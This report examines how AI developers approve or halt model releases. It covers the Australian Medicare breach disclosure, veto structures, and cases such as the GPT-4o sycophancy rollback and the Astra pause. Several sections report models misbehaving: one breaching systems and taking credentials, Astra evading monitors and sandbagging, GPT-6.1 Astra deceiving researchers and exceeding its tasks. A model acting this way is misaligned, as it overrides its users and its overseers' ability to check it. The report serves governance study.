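Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in the United States. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public at the United Nations in New York on 23 September.

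The prime minister's office learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI apparently did not notice it for the first 54 days, then found it while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. It emailed the agency 29 days later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after that. Faster detection would have saved the most time, but the 29-day delay is harder to excuse because OpenAI's security team already knew about the breach.

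OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's report of the hearing, he said OpenAI had since learned that it is better to tell affected organisations something has happened, even with partial information. OpenAI had told Hugging Face much faster, on 20 July, the day after detecting suspicious activity. That incident had set off an alarm and involved systems that were still at risk. The Medicare breach turned up in old records, and no emergency deadline seems to have applied.

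The wait did not produce a reliable account. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, but in its public statement at the end of September it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. There was a reasonable argument for waiting, since a vague warning can send another organisation's staff searching through the wrong systems and OpenAI was investigating many runs at once. Still, an early notice followed by corrections would have let the agency change any exposed credentials sooner.

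OpenAI also chose a slow route. It sent the email to an inbox for public tips about security weaknesses, which Services Australia checked once a day, and the email sat unread for nearly 36 hours. A call to the agency's round-the-clock cybersecurity operations centre, or to the national cybersecurity authorities, would probably have reached someone at once. The email correctly reported a security vulnerability, but the more important fact was that another company's AI model had already used it.

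It is less clear when OpenAI's executives learned of the breach. Bot Mutiny relays a Guardian report that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman had not mentioned it. Either OpenAI's internal escalation failed to reach Altman before he met the government concerned, or he knew and decided to stay silent, which would be a more serious failure.

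The government also caused delays. Its cybersecurity staff first treated the email as a possible vulnerability to validate, which is standard practice, and senior officials heard later. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence on 10 September, but the agency did not ask for details for another 12 days. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's incident processes worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise a novel incident like this one. Because officials were unsure how new the incident was, they did not consider its wider implications early enough.

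In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepted that it should have handled its response better. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. Services Australia was therefore relying on OpenAI to notice what its model had done and to decide when to tell anyone.

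## Who can approve or stop a release at the leading AI developers?

At most of the leading AI developers, a few senior executives decide whether to release a model, and the specialists who review the evidence can only advise them. At OpenAI the chief executive makes the decision, and at Anthropic the chief executive and one other officer make it. Boards can sometimes stop a release, but only if they hear about a problem in time.

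The developers wrote these rules for their most capable models and for harm on a very large scale. A weakness like the email assistant's leak would normally go through ordinary product review, which developers publish much less about.

### How a release gate works

A release gate is a point where a model or product cannot proceed until named people have reviewed specified evidence. It ends in a go/no-go decision to release, delay or cancel. A release can also have conditions, such as limiting access to selected customers. A launch blocker is a problem that the company must fix before release unless someone with authority grants an exception.

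Suppose the company with the email assistant wants to let it write to outside addresses. The change triggers a review. The red team provides evidence of how often new attacks make the assistant leak information, the security team gives advice, and the executive in charge of the product decides. The executive might approve the feature only with a confirmation step, or only for the company's own staff in the first month.

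A gate can fail at any of these points. If the rules cover only new models, the product team can add email sending to an existing assistant without review. If the security team gets the test results the evening before the launch, it can do little except agree. If nobody wrote down an acceptable leak rate, the executive can choose one after seeing the result, which is tempting when the launch date is already public. The company could avoid this by setting a limit in advance, say 0.5% per message, and blocking the launch if the rate exceeds it.

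### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's rules for releasing its most capable models. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping with biological and chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

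Each ability has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

OpenAI reviews every frontier model it plans to release outside the company. It also reviews any agent that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only its own staff will use it. A major change to an existing model, such as publishing its weights, also requires review if it makes the earlier reports out of date. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, settles unclear cases.

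An email assistant built on an existing model would probably not trigger this review. A new feature does so only if it has a plausible chance of taking the model over a threshold that earlier reports do not cover, and a stolen contract is far below that level of harm. OpenAI's framework also calls for formal security reviews and for several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure, but it doesn't name anyone who could hold back a product because of a prompt injection finding.

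The first evidence comes from automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. Staff test a version that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum, because someone may later find a way to get more out of the model.

The group receives the results in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold or that it hasn't, or ask for a closer study, such as attacks by human experts or tests by an outside organisation.

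For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways in which the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work and the risk that remains. They must also mention any notable gaps in this information. The group then has three options:

- It can find that the safeguards are good enough and recommend release.
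- It can ask for more tests of the safeguards.
- It can find that the safeguards are not good enough, and recommend stronger ones or a more limited release.

A limited release is often the practical compromise. For example, when OpenAI prepared to release its Astra model in September 2026, it planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions at first (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). The group should also try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That seems reasonable when a single safeguard is missing, but it may discourage the group from saying that a model isn't ready at all.

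### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any residual risk. None of the group's three options is a veto, and OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

It makes sense to let leaders bypass the group, because a committee that must approve every release could block one by never reaching a conclusion, without anyone having to defend that decision. But OpenAI sets no conditions for doing so, such as an emergency or an overdue report. It already has a fast track for urgent risks, so speed alone does not explain why leaders need such a broad power.

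The group's independence is also limited. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and may reappoint them. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes the final decision when the group needs one. A recommendation could therefore depend on the view of one person, chosen by the executive who will receive it. A member who objected to a popular launch might reasonably worry about not being reappointed, though there is no evidence that OpenAI has removed anyone for this reason.

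The group depends on other staff, including the Preparedness team, for its evidence. OpenAI disputes reports that it broke up that team and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review release decisions and demand reports from executives, but the framework does not require it to approve each release beforehand. The full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. A reversal can work if the model runs on OpenAI's own servers, because the company can switch it off, but it would be nearly useless if anyone can download the model's weights.

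Other commitments give the committee more power than the framework alone suggests. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When California's and Delaware's attorneys general agreed to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the terms included the committee's power to halt a release. The committee can use this added power only if it learns of a disagreement before the launch.

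If OpenAI's leaders overrule its Safety Advisory Group on a release, outsiders may never find out. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for releasing major models, and it keeps internal records of the group's decisions. But its Preparedness Framework doesn't require it to tell the public when leaders overrule the group. A short statement with each release, saying whether the decision followed the group's advice, would fix this without revealing dangerous details.

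### Which OpenAI company is responsible

The section on "allocation of responsibility for risk management" in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, assigns responsibility mostly to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's AI law for covered models in the United States. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and its directors oversee severe risks for EU purposes. OpenAI refers readers to its Preparedness Framework for details of how release decisions work.

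If the chief executive approves a worldwide release but the Irish directors consider the risk too high, the Irish company could presumably refuse to offer the model in the EU, where it is the legal provider. But the governance framework describes the directors' role as oversight and gives no procedure for such a refusal. It would be safer to settle this before a dispute, since a launch can reach every country on the same day.

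Under its governance framework, OpenAI will not release a model whose residual risk is above an acceptable level until it has added enough safeguards. But OpenAI also decides what level is acceptable. The company says it allows a margin for error, and that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out.

Staff must also record why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable changes could undermine that conclusion. For example, if a release depends on there being no widely effective jailbreak, finding one should reopen the decision. An ordinary company could do the same with the email assistant by recording that its approval lapses if the leak rate rises above 0.5%.

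Security leaders have only an indirect role. OpenAI's chief information security officer can propose changes to the governance framework, as can the general counsel, the head of safety systems and several others. The Safety Advisory Group also considers security controls as part of its evidence. But neither framework requires the security chief's signature before a release.

### Training and internal use

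Approval just before public release comes too late for some risks. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing at OpenAI, and the model that entered the Medicare portal was never meant for release. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, may therefore need its own approval step.

OpenAI's published rules cover internal use only in part. The Preparedness Framework applies to major agents that only staff use. It also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber ability. The governance framework covers internal use "in some cases", for risks from a model getting around human oversight.

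OpenAI has since added more controls. When it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it described a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" (*Safety overview*, 2026). Work stops if the model fails a blocking test. The announcement does not name the person who can overrule a failed test, which matters because researchers might want to use the model to study why it failed.

OpenAI has also published guidelines for reinforcement learning. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risk. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

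*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI's review of a training run is supposed to work. A member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case, writes a dissent and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the training run alone.

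The Safety and Security Committee should have access to the safety case, and auditors should have enough access to check it. If someone finds a new problem that undermines the case, such as a security flaw, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that research leaders also answer for the safety case and any incident in their performance reviews. This gives them a personal reason to care about more than finishing on time. OpenAI says it is implementing these recommendations and expects to change them.

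| Stage at OpenAI | Main evidence | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier reinforcement learning | Safety case and written dissent | Any one of the senior leaders who review it; an unanswered high-priority alert also pauses the run |
| Internal use of Astra-class models | Alignment tests | A failed test blocks use; OpenAI names no individual decision-maker |
| Public release | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse the decision |

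OpenAI's head of safety can veto a training run under the new guidelines but has no similar right over a public release under the Preparedness Framework. One possible justification is that a dangerous model can escape control during training, which a later check can't undo. But release exposes the model to many more attackers, so if an individual veto is useful for training, it is hard to see why there should be none for release.

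OpenAI may still change its release rules. In August 2026, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would expand its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, when many of its concerns were theoretical. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its training practices. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

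The delay matters because, in the April 2025 version, OpenAI committed to "halt further development" of any Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release under the existing framework. By then it had delayed parts of Astra's development and strengthened its protections, but it had not published the updated rules it had expected to need.

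### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, gives the decision on whether to release a model to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. Their main evidence is a Risk Report, in which Anthropic describes the risks from its models and argues that they are acceptable. Outside reviewers examine some of these reports.

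The officer has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group. If both people must agree, the officer can block a release by refusing. The officer's independence depends on who holds the post. Jared Kaplan, who took it in October 2024, is a co-founder of Anthropic and leads its scientific work. A founder can probably stand up to a chief executive better than most employees can, but someone responsible for building better models also has reasons to want them released.

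If an Anthropic Risk Report relies largely on risks that competitors already pose, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company.

If a competitor already sells a model that helps criminals find software flaws, Anthropic could argue that releasing a similar model would add little danger. This may be true, but every developer can make the same argument, and each release makes it easier for the next developer to do so. Executives worried about losing customers are poorly placed to judge this argument alone.

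The word "largely" is the weak point, because the executives who oversee the Risk Report may also influence whether its case is judged to depend on competitors enough to need a vote. The board and the trust could ask to see every Risk Report in draft and decide that for themselves.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company weaken its safeguards if another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that weakening its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

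These conditions limit what OpenAI can do, which Anthropic's extra vote alone does not. But OpenAI requires no special approval from its board. Combining the two would be stronger than either, because directors would have specific conditions to check.

Anthropic's board and trust had a weaker role under the October 2024 version of the policy. The chief executive and the officer made the decision, then had to share it and the supporting reports with both bodies before going ahead. Prior notice has some value because directors can object before the launch, but under an approval rule, the release cannot go ahead if they don't review the report.

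### How other developers decide

Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level needs a safety case that the appropriate governance body inside Google finds adequate before general release. The company extended this approach to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The committees' approval is binding within the company, but their members are Google staff.

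Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework for frontier models, the executives responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision after receiving test results and a recommendation. Microsoft commits to pausing development and release if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. Separate product reviews cover features such as Copilot Cowork.

Under Meta's framework from the same month, a leadership team can approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. OpenAI's advisory group has much the same options, but Meta's team makes the decision itself. Meta also limits who can use a high-risk model inside the company.

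Under Amazon's February 2025 framework, if tests show that a model has crossed a critical threshold, the testers report this to the senior vice president in charge of building the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards and decide whether to release the model. The chief security officer learns of the problem directly, which is better than relying on the model's builders to pass it on, but the framework doesn't give that officer an individual veto.

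xAI, the developer of Grok, had the least developed approval rules of the five. In its August 2025 framework, it planned to give each major risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, an owner who would work to reduce it. That helps with responsibility for safeguards, but it leaves open who could refuse a release if one of those owners considered the safeguards inadequate.

| Developer and date of rules | Adviser, and who appoints it | Decider | Who else can veto or reverse | Separate security sign-off | Internal deployment |
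|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Safety Advisory Group, appointed by leadership | Chief executive or delegate | Board | No | Partly |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Company staff and outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, if the case relies largely on competitors' risks | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Company staff who prepare the safety case | Internal governance bodies | None named | No | Large-scale use of some models |
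| Microsoft, February 2025 | Company's assessment staff | Executives for AI governance, or delegates | None named | No | Pause rule covers development |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with other company reviewers | Leadership team | None named | No | Limits on access to high-risk models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Company's testing team | Senior leadership | None named | Security chief receives the report | Focus is on public release |
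| xAI, August 2025 | Planned risk owners, chosen by the company | None named | None named | No | No separate gate |

The last five rows use rules from 2025, and companies revise these documents often. Someone may still have the power where the table says "None named", because a company's board can normally overrule its executives even if the safety policy doesn't mention it. But a named power is more useful when a decision is urgent, because staff know whom to call and the board can't say the matter was outside its role.

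### Advice or a veto

The main argument for a single accountable executive is that somebody has to weigh risks against costs. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it covers. A safety committee could keep asking for more monitoring without having to find the computing power, but a chief executive can free it up by delaying something else. A single decision-maker also can't blame a committee if the decision goes wrong. Schuett similarly warns that splitting responsibility for risk among top executives can dilute it.

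The argument for an independent veto is that the executive who approves a release benefits from it, while other people bear much of the harm. An adviser can explain the danger clearly and still be overruled because a competitor is about to launch. If the executive also appoints the adviser, some staff objections may go unheard.

A simple calculation shows what each arrangement gains and loses. Suppose three reviewers each spot 60% of unsafe releases but also object to 10% of safe ones, and that they make their mistakes independently. (These figures are invented.)

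| Rule | Unsafe releases stopped | Safe releases wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60% | 10% |
| Two of the three must object | 65% | 3% |
| Any one of the three can veto | 94% | 27% |

Giving each of three reviewers a veto catches far more unsafe releases, because one gets through only if all three miss the problem (0.4³, or 6.4%). But it also stops more than a quarter of safe releases. A majority vote mostly reduces false alarms and adds little protection, so it would suit decisions where delay does a lot of harm and mistakes are easy to reverse.

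The three reviewers could instead only advise, with an executive deciding whenever any of them objects. If the executive accepts 90% of the sound objections and 30% of the mistaken ones, the company stops 84% of unsafe releases and only 8% of safe ones, which is arguably better than the veto. But if pressure to launch leads the executive to accept only half of the sound objections, the company stops 47% of unsafe releases, fewer than a single reviewer would. Advisory review can work very well, but its results depend on the judgment of the executive, who has the strongest reason to ignore it.

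The calculation overstates how well all these arrangements work because it assumes that the reviewers make independent mistakes. If all three read the same report, and it covers only tests of a filter against the attacks used to design it, they may all miss the same weakness. Three vetoes would then give little more protection than one. The written dissent in OpenAI's training guidelines may therefore matter as much as the vetoes, because the dissenter can look for evidence that the original team didn't collect.

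A temporary veto might be a fair compromise. The head of safety or the chief information security officer could hold a release for up to two weeks, and only the board could lift the hold early. At the end of the hold, the chief executive would decide whether to release the model, after answering the objection in writing. If major models come out about every 110 days, a two-week hold is about 13% of that interval. The delay is noticeable, so officers would probably use the power sparingly, but it gives directors time to learn of the dispute before the launch.

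Publishing a model's weights deserves a stricter rule because the company can't take them back. A permanent veto that only the board can override seems justified in that case. Security updates need a looser rule because blocking one can leave customers with a weaker model. For example, a new version might resist prompt injection much better but leave some other risk unresolved. Reviewers should therefore compare each update with the model people already use, and approve it if it makes those people safer overall.

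## What happened when release reviews came under pressure?

In six cases from 2022 to 2026, someone had doubts about a model that other people wanted to launch. In the earlier cases, companies bypassed a review or overrode the doubters. In 2026, OpenAI delayed one model and cancelled another. None of the cases began with an outside researcher reporting an AI security finding, but anyone who reports one also depends on somebody inside the company being able to delay a launch.

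### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

According to OpenAI's update for the UK's AI Safety Summit (OpenAI, 2023), OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose approval either company needed to deploy a model above a certain level of capability. Neither company needed the board's approval to train a model. GPT-4 was the first model the board had to review. The update dates from October 2023, about a year after the test in India, and the rule may have been less settled when the test took place.

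In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without their knowledge, before the safety board had cleared the model. The New Yorker reported this in April 2026 after more than 100 interviews, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

Microsoft decided to run the test, although OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's directors, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Altman told the board in winter 2022 that Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that the committee had approved only one.

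Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests involved GPT-4, and confirmed it only after the New Yorker article appeared. Elon Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, to testify about the tests in May 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI. She said the model itself had not been a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, the AI company Musk founded.

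Campbell's point about precedent seems right. Most models that a safety board reviews will turn out to be fairly harmless. If companies skip the review whenever they expect no harm, the board will have little practice and less authority when a dangerous model arrives. There is a good argument for a quick approval route for small tests, since a limited test in one country may be a sensible way to find problems and people may work around a slow board. But a company shouldn't run such a test without approval.

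The test also exposed a weakness in the joint board's design. OpenAI said in 2023 that it distributed the weights of its most powerful models only to Microsoft. Microsoft was the only outside company that had to obey the safety board, and having the weights made it the company best able to ignore the board. A technical control, such as keeping the model from Bing's engineers until the safety board had signed, would have been harder to bypass.

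### A claimed exemption from the safety board

Powerful models still needed the safety board's approval when Altman, according to Mira Murati, told her that the legal department had decided a new one did not need to go through the board. Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, described the exchange in a video deposition shown in court on 6 May 2026. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

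Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. His account did not match Altman's, and Murati sent the model to the safety board anyway, according to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*. So Murati made the final decision, acting on what Kwon told her.

What happened next is less clear. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo and argued that Altman had released it without a safety review. If it was the same model, Molo's claim is hard to reconcile with Murati's account. The safety board might have received the model but not finished its review before the release, or Molo may have overstated his case.

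Altman's reported answers in court were about his honesty in general. When Molo asked if he was completely trustworthy, Altman said "I believe so", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He also called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He did not confirm or deny the conversation with Murati in either answer. OpenAI responded more broadly that Musk had sued mainly to undermine a competitor.

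Murati's account is fairly credible because she gave it under oath and said she had checked with Kwon at the time. But she now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, and Musk's side had an interest in presenting her evidence. Kwon's answer, as she relayed it, suggests that the legal department had granted no exemption, but it doesn't show whether Altman lied or misunderstood something a lawyer told him.

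David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a company's directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour and had asked him to assume their version of events was true, so his testimony is not evidence of what happened. His argument about what directors should tolerate is much the same as the one Campbell made about precedent.

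Either way, a spoken message was a poor basis for skipping a review. Murati's check was easy, but it depended on her being senior enough to question the chief executive. A junior engineer who heard that the lawyers had approved a launch would probably have gone ahead. Whoever can grant an exemption should send it in writing directly to the reviewers, and the launch should stay blocked until they receive it. If the product manager for the email assistant says the security team has waived a retest, the reviewers should be able to see the waiver.

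OpenAI's directors were in a worse position than Murati because much of what they knew came from Altman. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". A board can't make much use of its power to reverse a release when it doubts what the CEO tells it.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI checked model updates with automated tests, sessions with expert testers, safety evaluations and small trials with users. Safety problems could stop a launch, but complaints about a model's personality were not formally grounds for stopping one.

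On 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the people in the trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

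OpenAI's review presents the launch as a decision by the company and names no individual. The company gave favourable figures more weight than the testers' unease, which it later described as "the wrong call". By the night of Sunday 27 April it had changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to withdraw the update, which took about a day.

The trial was likely to miss this problem because it measured whether users liked a model that had been trained partly to please them. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it later concluded that this had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. If 55% of users preferred the new version and one in 1,000 had a conversation that did real harm (both figures are invented), a trial that counted preferences would look like a success. The testers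 were the only source of evidence without this bias.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would formally treat problems with deception, reliability, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch. It promised to block launches based on indirect measures or testers' impressions, even when trial results looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try updates early and give feedback.

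The drawback of the new rule is that testers' impressions are often wrong and every launch makes someone uneasy, so a company that stopped for every doubt would release very little. It may be better to respond to a vague doubt by delaying the launch for a few days while someone builds a test for the suspected problem. For example, a tester might say that a new model for the email assistant seems too eager to please. That could be harmless, or the model could now be more likely to follow instructions in strangers' emails, which the red team could check by repeating its earlier attacks.

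### The pause before Astra

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework called for a halt at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update its rules before reaching that level. It also required additional safeguards during development for models it forecast would reach Critical, even before they were formally classified.

Two events in the summer of 2026 tested these rules. The Hugging Face incident in July led OpenAI to pause some of its training. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI staff concluded that they could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the incident. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

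| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks |
| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Said its largest planned training run was still on hold and that it would change the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large run it had paused, apparently the same one |
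| 1 September | Classed Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | Said it was still working on a framework to codify its training practices |

OpenAI doesn't seem to have updated its Preparedness Framework before the Critical classification. Its announcement on 1 September linked the framework's name to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the April 2025 version. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way in August, but Astra reached the public first. The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May deals with regulatory obligations, so it doesn't substitute for an update.

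OpenAI's announcements do not name the people who ordered the pause or approved the restart. The rules then in force gave the release decision to the chief executive or a delegate. In a briefing for reporters, the chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency". Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said the company's requirements for safe development varied with the level of risk. Both comments appear in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The article called the original framework obsolete, whereas OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that would build on the framework. OpenAI also said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

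It is debatable whether OpenAI kept to its rules. In its defence, it held back work that a competitor might have continued. In August it set out stricter controls, including isolated test environments, encryption of the model's weights and monitoring of all Astra's tool use. It could also argue that it had now specified the safeguards the framework required. An expectation that an update would come first is weaker than a promise.

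However, OpenAI wrote the new requirements in a few weeks, while preparing to release the model they applied to. Outsiders had no published Critical standard to check the result against. OpenAI also told reporters that it would "slow down" Astra's development until safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), although the framework uses the word "halt" for a Critical model. Some smaller-scale training continued throughout late August.

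OpenAI classed Astra as Critical in the same announcement in which it judged the safeguards sufficient for release. At no point had it publicly declared the model Critical while still lacking safeguards it considered adequate, so the halt never clearly applied. Nothing suggests that OpenAI delayed the classification for this reason, and it had applied many of the controls since early August. Still, a company could avoid a halt under such a rule by waiting to classify a model until the safeguards were ready. A stronger rule would start the halt as soon as staff can't rule out that a model has reached the threshold, and end it only when the company has published the standard and shown that it meets it.

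OpenAI had evidence that the extra work had improved Astra. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, staff gave models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems. OpenAI found that Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, and that Astra never did.

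Resistance to prompt injection also improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in tests with hostile instructions hidden in outside content, the model resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23%. That cuts successful attacks from about 38 in 1,000 to about two. For a company with an email assistant, this may be the most useful result in the release, though an attacker who can send hundreds of messages would still have a chance.

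Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and sometimes got sabotage tasks past the monitors. OpenAI disclosed this on the day of release and noted that the evidence came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. Six days later, it added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

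The pause shows that a leading developer can stop valuable training for safety reasons, at least for a few weeks and after a public embarrassment. The breach had already shown the harm weak controls could cause, and it is hard to say whether the evidence about Astra would have been enough to prompt the pause without the breach. Someone who raises the first warning about a new kind of risk will not have a recent disaster to cite as evidence.

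### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

By the time OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra, it had several grounds under its own rules for stopping a model that behaved badly. After the GPT-4o episode, it had promised to treat deception and unreliability as launch blockers. It also required an Astra-class model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, and people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But in internal tests, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI cancelled the launch, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). The news came out a day before the company's annual developer conference, according to Deccan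 Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

The chief executive or a delegate would have made this decision too. The reported reason was safety, which is plausible, but a model that ignores instructions and opens apps without permission is also a bad product, particularly if it is sold as needing no supervision. Safety and sales staff may well have wanted the same thing. GPT-4o was a harder test for a review because customers loved it but testers distrusted it.

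Some of OpenAI's procedures had changed by the time it released GPT-6.2 in November. It had published its safety-case guidelines on 28 September. By October, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, it had extended its monitoring beyond work that involved tools to every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. These changes make it more likely that staff will notice bad behaviour during training, when they can still correct it.

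They don't show how the model itself changed. The best evidence would be both models' results on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. Suppose the cancelled model had exceeded its permissions in 2% of long tasks (an invented figure). Its successor would then need to complete about 150 independent tasks without a violation before OpenAI could be 95% confident that its rate was below 2%. Even then, a model trained to pass those tests might do well on them and fail on others, so some of the tasks should be new.

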